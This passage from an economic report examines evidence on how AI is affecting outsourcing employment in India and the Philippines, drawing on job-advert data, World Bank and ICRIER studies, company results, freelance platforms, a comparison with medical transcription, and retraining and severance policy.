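The steepest falls appear in job adverts. Bjurman Bergman and Wang use online listings collected by the company Lightcast to compare the number of adverts with the level in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. By 2024, adverts for Philippine call-centre clerks and for IT workers had each fallen below half that level. There were more adverts for shop assistants than in 2022.

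It may seem impossible for call-centre adverts to halve while call-centre employment grows. But employers advertise to replace people who leave as well as to expand:

people to hire = new jobs + people who leave

A hypothetical call centre with 1,000 agents adds 80 jobs in a good year and loses 320 people, so it has to hire 400. In a weaker year it adds 40 jobs and loses only 160 people, because agents have fewer places to go, so it hires 200. Its job adverts halve even though its workforce is still growing. Infosys's staff turnover fell from 14.3 percent to 12.7 percent in a year, which fits this pattern.

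The fall in adverts is therefore a poor measure of lost jobs, but it matters a great deal to people looking for work. In this example, a school leaver has half as many openings to apply for. The comparison with shop assistants makes a general slump in the Philippine economy an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out tighter budgets at American companies, which would affect Manila's call centres but not its shops.

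Studies of South Asia have found a similar decline. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), a set of slides by the World Bank's chief economist for the region, compares adverts for BPO occupations with adverts for other work before and after ChatGPT appeared. After accounting for lasting differences between occupations and for changes that affected all of them in the same month, it finds that BPO adverts fell relative to the rest. The slides call this "job losses" in some places and a "hiring slowdown" in another. Only "hiring slowdown" matches the data, because job adverts measure hiring and not dismissals.

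India's exports of computer services surged over the same period, which counts against the expectation that automation would shrink the outsourcing trade straight away. But computer services are mostly software, so they are a weak guide to call centres.

A related World Bank analysis groups occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Listings in the most exposed occupations fell by around 20 percent relative to others, according to South Asian Herald. This figure is also relative, so if other listings had risen by 25 percent, the number in the exposed occupations would be unchanged (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Jobs requiring AI skills paid about 30 percent more than other professional jobs, and their share of listings rose from 2.9 percent in January 2023 to 6.5 percent in March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*. That share was still too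 small to provide work for most people looking for it.

### Indian employers that adopted AI before ChatGPT

The most careful study of Indian hiring, *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023), covers an earlier kind of AI. It examines about 15.5 million service-sector adverts posted between 2010 and 2019 on India's largest jobs website. Companies rarely publish what software they use, so the researchers treated an advert for machine-learning skills as a sign that an employer was adopting AI.

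The researchers measured how closely the jobs each employer was advertising around 2010 resembled tasks in later AI patents. An employer with many actuaries, for example, had more reason to adopt AI than one with few. The researchers used this difference to predict which employers would adopt AI, then checked whether those employers' other hiring grew more slowly. Comparing actual adopters directly with other employers would have been misleading, because adopters may be better managed or growing faster. The method works only if employers with many actuaries would have grown at the same rate as the rest without AI. A slump in insurance could look like an effect of AI, although the researchers compared employers within the same industry and city to reduce that risk.

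Employers predicted to adopt AI did hire less. In the newer estimates in *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2024), a 1 percent higher predicted chance of adopting AI lowered growth in non-AI job adverts by 8.1 percentage points between 2010–12 and 2017–19. An employer whose adverts would otherwise have grown by 20 percent would have seen growth of about 12 percent. Growth in the median wage offered also fell by 4 percentage points, mainly because a smaller share of the adverts were for well-paid jobs.

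The losses fell on managers and professionals, and on work that involved analysis and prediction. This contradicts the expectation that routine office work would be lost first, at least for the AI of the 2010s. But these results are for individual employers. Across whole districts, the researchers found no significant effect on hiring or employment, perhaps because other companies hired more or because AI was still too rare to matter. They also left out IT companies, which employ many of the workers this report is about, and their data are too old to cover generative AI.

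One company the researchers visited expanded its offshore work while it automated, as M\*Modal did around 2011. In CSAE's *AI and Services-led Growth*, an Oxford research podcast, Katherine Stapleton describes a Bangalore business where doctors read scans for clients such as Britain's National Health Service. It hired engineers to build software that screened the scans before the doctors saw them. The doctors got through more scans, and the company took on more foreign work. The researchers can't tell from a company visit how long such growth lasts.

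### Freelancers

Freelance platforms should show the effects of AI early, because a client there usually buys a single task, such as a translation, and can stop buying the next day.

Several studies reviewed by Bjurman Bergman and Wang suggest that demand and pay on these platforms have fallen for simple text work, such as copy-editing and proofreading. Early research suggests that image generators are also reducing both for simple design work. The review has no separate figure for transcription and mentions transcription software only as a tool that lets freelancers offer services they once lacked the skills for. For translation, the best available figure is still the one Mousa cites, a fall of more than 20 percent in posted hourly rates on Upwork.

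Upwork's own researchers found that earnings per contract rose by an average of 11.5 percent among freelancers affected by AI. But this average can rise even if freelancers as a group earn less. Suppose a translator has three contracts in a month, worth $50, $50 and $200. She earns $300, or $100 per contract. If she loses one of the $50 contracts to software, her earnings fall to $250 but her average rises to $125. The figure would be more reassuring if it came with the number of contracts.

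None of these results is specific to India or the Philippines. They are most relevant to people who work as the small transcription subcontractors did, paid by the piece with no guarantee of further work. A salaried call-centre agent has a little more protection, because her employer can move her to other calls.

### Exposure is a forecast about tasks

Much of the alarm about outsourcing rests on measures of exposure, which estimate how closely AI's abilities match the tasks in an occupation. Some versions then adjust for complementarity, meaning how far people in the job are likely to work alongside the software instead of losing work to it. The World Bank's slides use

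adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − complementarity)

Suppose a doctor and a call-centre agent both have an exposure score of 6. If complementarity is 0.6 for the doctor and 0.3 for the agent (invented values), their adjusted scores are 2.4 and 4.2. The agent is at greater risk, but the scores only rank occupations, so 4.2 isn't a percentage of jobs or a number of years.

Bjurman Bergman and Wang report that more than 40 percent of Philippine employment consists of routine tasks vulnerable to automation. That figure measures exposure and is not a forecast of job losses. When IBPAP asked its members what had happened so far, only 8 percent of companies reported job losses from AI, while 13 percent reported gains. Shares of companies are a poor guide to the number of jobs affected, but the survey does cover changes that companies say have already happened.

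Exposure to AI doesn't reliably predict whether demand for an occupation will rise or fall. The World Bank found that listings fell in the most exposed occupations. But when ICRIER surveyed 651 Indian IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026, it found that demand was growing fastest in the most exposed occupations, particularly technical and analytical ones. The World Bank's sample covers every kind of employer in South Asia that advertises online, not just IT firms. An IT company may want more programmers because AI makes each one more useful, while a bank may stop hiring clerks for the same reason. The ICRIER survey also relies on managers' reports rather than job listings.

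### Other reasons for weak hiring

AI's effects on outsourcing jobs are hard to measure because ChatGPT was released just as the hiring boom that followed the pandemic was ending, and clients have been cautious ever since.

Weak demand from clients explains a good deal of the slowdown. If clients are buying less, revenue and headcount should slow together, whereas AI should let revenue grow faster than headcount. In the July–September quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS after adjusting for exchange rates, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Their headcounts grew slightly faster, by 1.4 and 0.7 percent, which looks like weak demand rather than automation. Vasu also describes the relation between hiring and revenue as "largely still linear".

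One quarter is weak evidence, though. TCS said it had deliberately hired ahead of future work. HCLTech had reported the reverse three months earlier, cutting its workforce by 1.4 percent in a quarter when its revenue was 13.9 percent higher than a year before. That revenue figure is in rupees, so any fall in the rupee against the dollar would have inflated it.

Over-hiring after the pandemic must explain part of the slowdown in BPO. Indian companies added 177,000 people in one exceptional year, and a company that hires two years' worth of staff in one year can be expected to pause. That year is therefore a poor baseline, and so is late 2022, when the comparison of Philippine job adverts starts. But the pause should end once enough people have left to clear the surplus, and with turnover at Indian companies above 12 percent a year, that should take less than four years.

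Many foreign companies have also opened their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, and give them work that once went to contractors. If a bank moves 500 jobs from TCS to its own centre in Hyderabad, TCS shrinks but the number of jobs in India stays the same. Nasscom calls these centres one of the industry's growth engines, and hiring figures support that. The five largest IT companies added only 3,097 people in the first half of a year in which the whole industry added an estimated 135,000, so most of the new jobs must have been elsewhere. TCS's layoffs are therefore a poor measure of Indian employment. The growth of these centres is less reassuring for call-centre agents, unless the centres also take calls.

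These explanations fit Indian software companies better than they fit call centres. Clients' own centres and slow budgets can explain much of what has happened at TCS and Infosys, but not why adverts for BPO jobs across South Asia fell relative to adverts for other occupations. A slump in foreign demand for outsourcing could have contributed to that fall.

### Hiring, revenue and prices compared with transcription

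The history of transcription companies shows what happened to one outsourced service when software took over much of the labour. The table compares that history with the latest evidence on outsourcing.

| | Transcription | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | US graduates struggled to find work from about 2011, while jobs were already falling fast | BPO growth close to zero; TCS cut nearly 20,000 jobs, then resumed hiring | Adverts halved by 2024, but trade counts still rise |
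| Revenue and headcount | MedQuist's revenue and workforce both fell in the late 2000s | Revenue up 6.1%, headcount up 2.3% | Revenue forecast to rise with little or no extra staff |
| Prices | Line rates fell for years | Some clients demand cuts; profit margins have held | Clients often require guaranteed yearly savings |

Hiring doesn't always stop before layoffs start. American hospitals closed whole transcription departments while colleges were still training typists. In India, TCS made large cuts and then resumed recruiting graduates. A hiring freeze is a natural first step for a company with high turnover, but an employer that loses a contract or closes a centre can go straight to layoffs.

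The clearest difference is that MedQuist's transcription revenue was falling even as its software improved, whereas outsourcing revenue in India and the Philippines is still growing each year. As long as that continues, companies can raise output per worker by 3 or 4 percent a year without cutting jobs overall. If revenue stopped growing, the same gain would eliminate one job in every 25 to 35 each year.

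Prices are harder to judge because contracts are private. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports operating margins of 24 percent at TCS and 21 percent at Infosys in the July–September quarter, both unchanged from the quarter before. Margins can stay stable while prices fall, if costs fall too. A company with a 24 percent margin spends $76 for every $100 of revenue. If its client pushes the price down to $90, it has to cut its costs to $68.40 to keep the same margin. Dhruvaraj gives AI-led productivity as one reason the companies held their margins, so they may be cutting costs to offset lower prices, much as MedQuist did in the late 2000s.

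Call centres could change faster than these averages suggest. Software that summarises calls already saves Philippine agents 30 to 60 seconds per call, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. Some companies they interviewed expect AI to handle up to half of simple calls, such as password resets, within three years. Suppose simple calls fill 40 percent of agents' time (an invented figure). Losing half of them would remove a fifth of the work. If demand grew by 4 percent a year for other reasons over those three years, employment would still end about 10 percent lower (0.8 × 1.04³ ≈ 0.90). That would be roughly 170,000 jobs in the Philippines, though no trade count has yet shown a fall.

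The same companies worry about a shortage of qualified recruits. Only about 15 percent of applicants succeed now, and agents who handle only complaints and difficult payments will need more skill than those who also reset passwords. Companies could therefore report a labour shortage while rejecting more applicants than before.

### Retraining, severance and income support

Governments and companies have mostly responded with training, which they measure by the number of people trained. KPMG (2026) reports that 1.58 million people benefited from FutureSkills Prime, an Indian government programme, in the 2025 fiscal year. Nasscom says companies have trained more than 2 million people in AI, about a third of the workforce, including 200,000 to 300,000 at an advanced level. Neither figure measures how many people kept a job or found a better one because of the training. That would require comparing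 trainees with similar people who didn't get a place, and neither source reports such a comparison.

A foreword to NITI Aayog's *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) describes India's challenge as "not one of displacement, but of transition" and calls for large-scale redeployment and retraining. That is a fair description of an industry that is still adding jobs. But a manual tester whose employer has let her go has already been displaced, and her former employer's courses won't reach her. The benefits of the American programme in Tawil's paper faded, which is a reason not to rely on courses alone.

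The Philippine companies and workers in the World Bank's case study mostly saw AI as a helper. Many accepted that large-scale retraining might be necessary, but Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that it had not yet happened. Some companies feared that the industry was in denial. Others avoided AI tools in case the tools learned enough to replace them.

Evidence on notice and severance is even scarcer. Kerala's government won seven months' pay for CorroHealth's staff, which serves as income support while an experienced coder looks for suitable work. That payment depended on a government willing to fight over one closure, and on the company having dismissed nearly 800 people at once. If a company cut the same number of jobs by not replacing people who left, no labour officer would step in.

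So far, much of the adjustment in outsourcing has come through employers advertising fewer jobs. Notice periods, severance and unemployment pay are a poor match for this because they help people who lose a job. A graduate who was never hired has no employer to give her notice and no lost wage to replace. Training, public job schemes or job-search support could help her, but only if somebody checks that they lead to jobs.

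Small companies are likely to have the most trouble. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that multinationals in the Philippines and Uzbekistan had their own AI tools and compulsory training, while smaller local firms relied on general-purpose software and had few employees who could adapt it.
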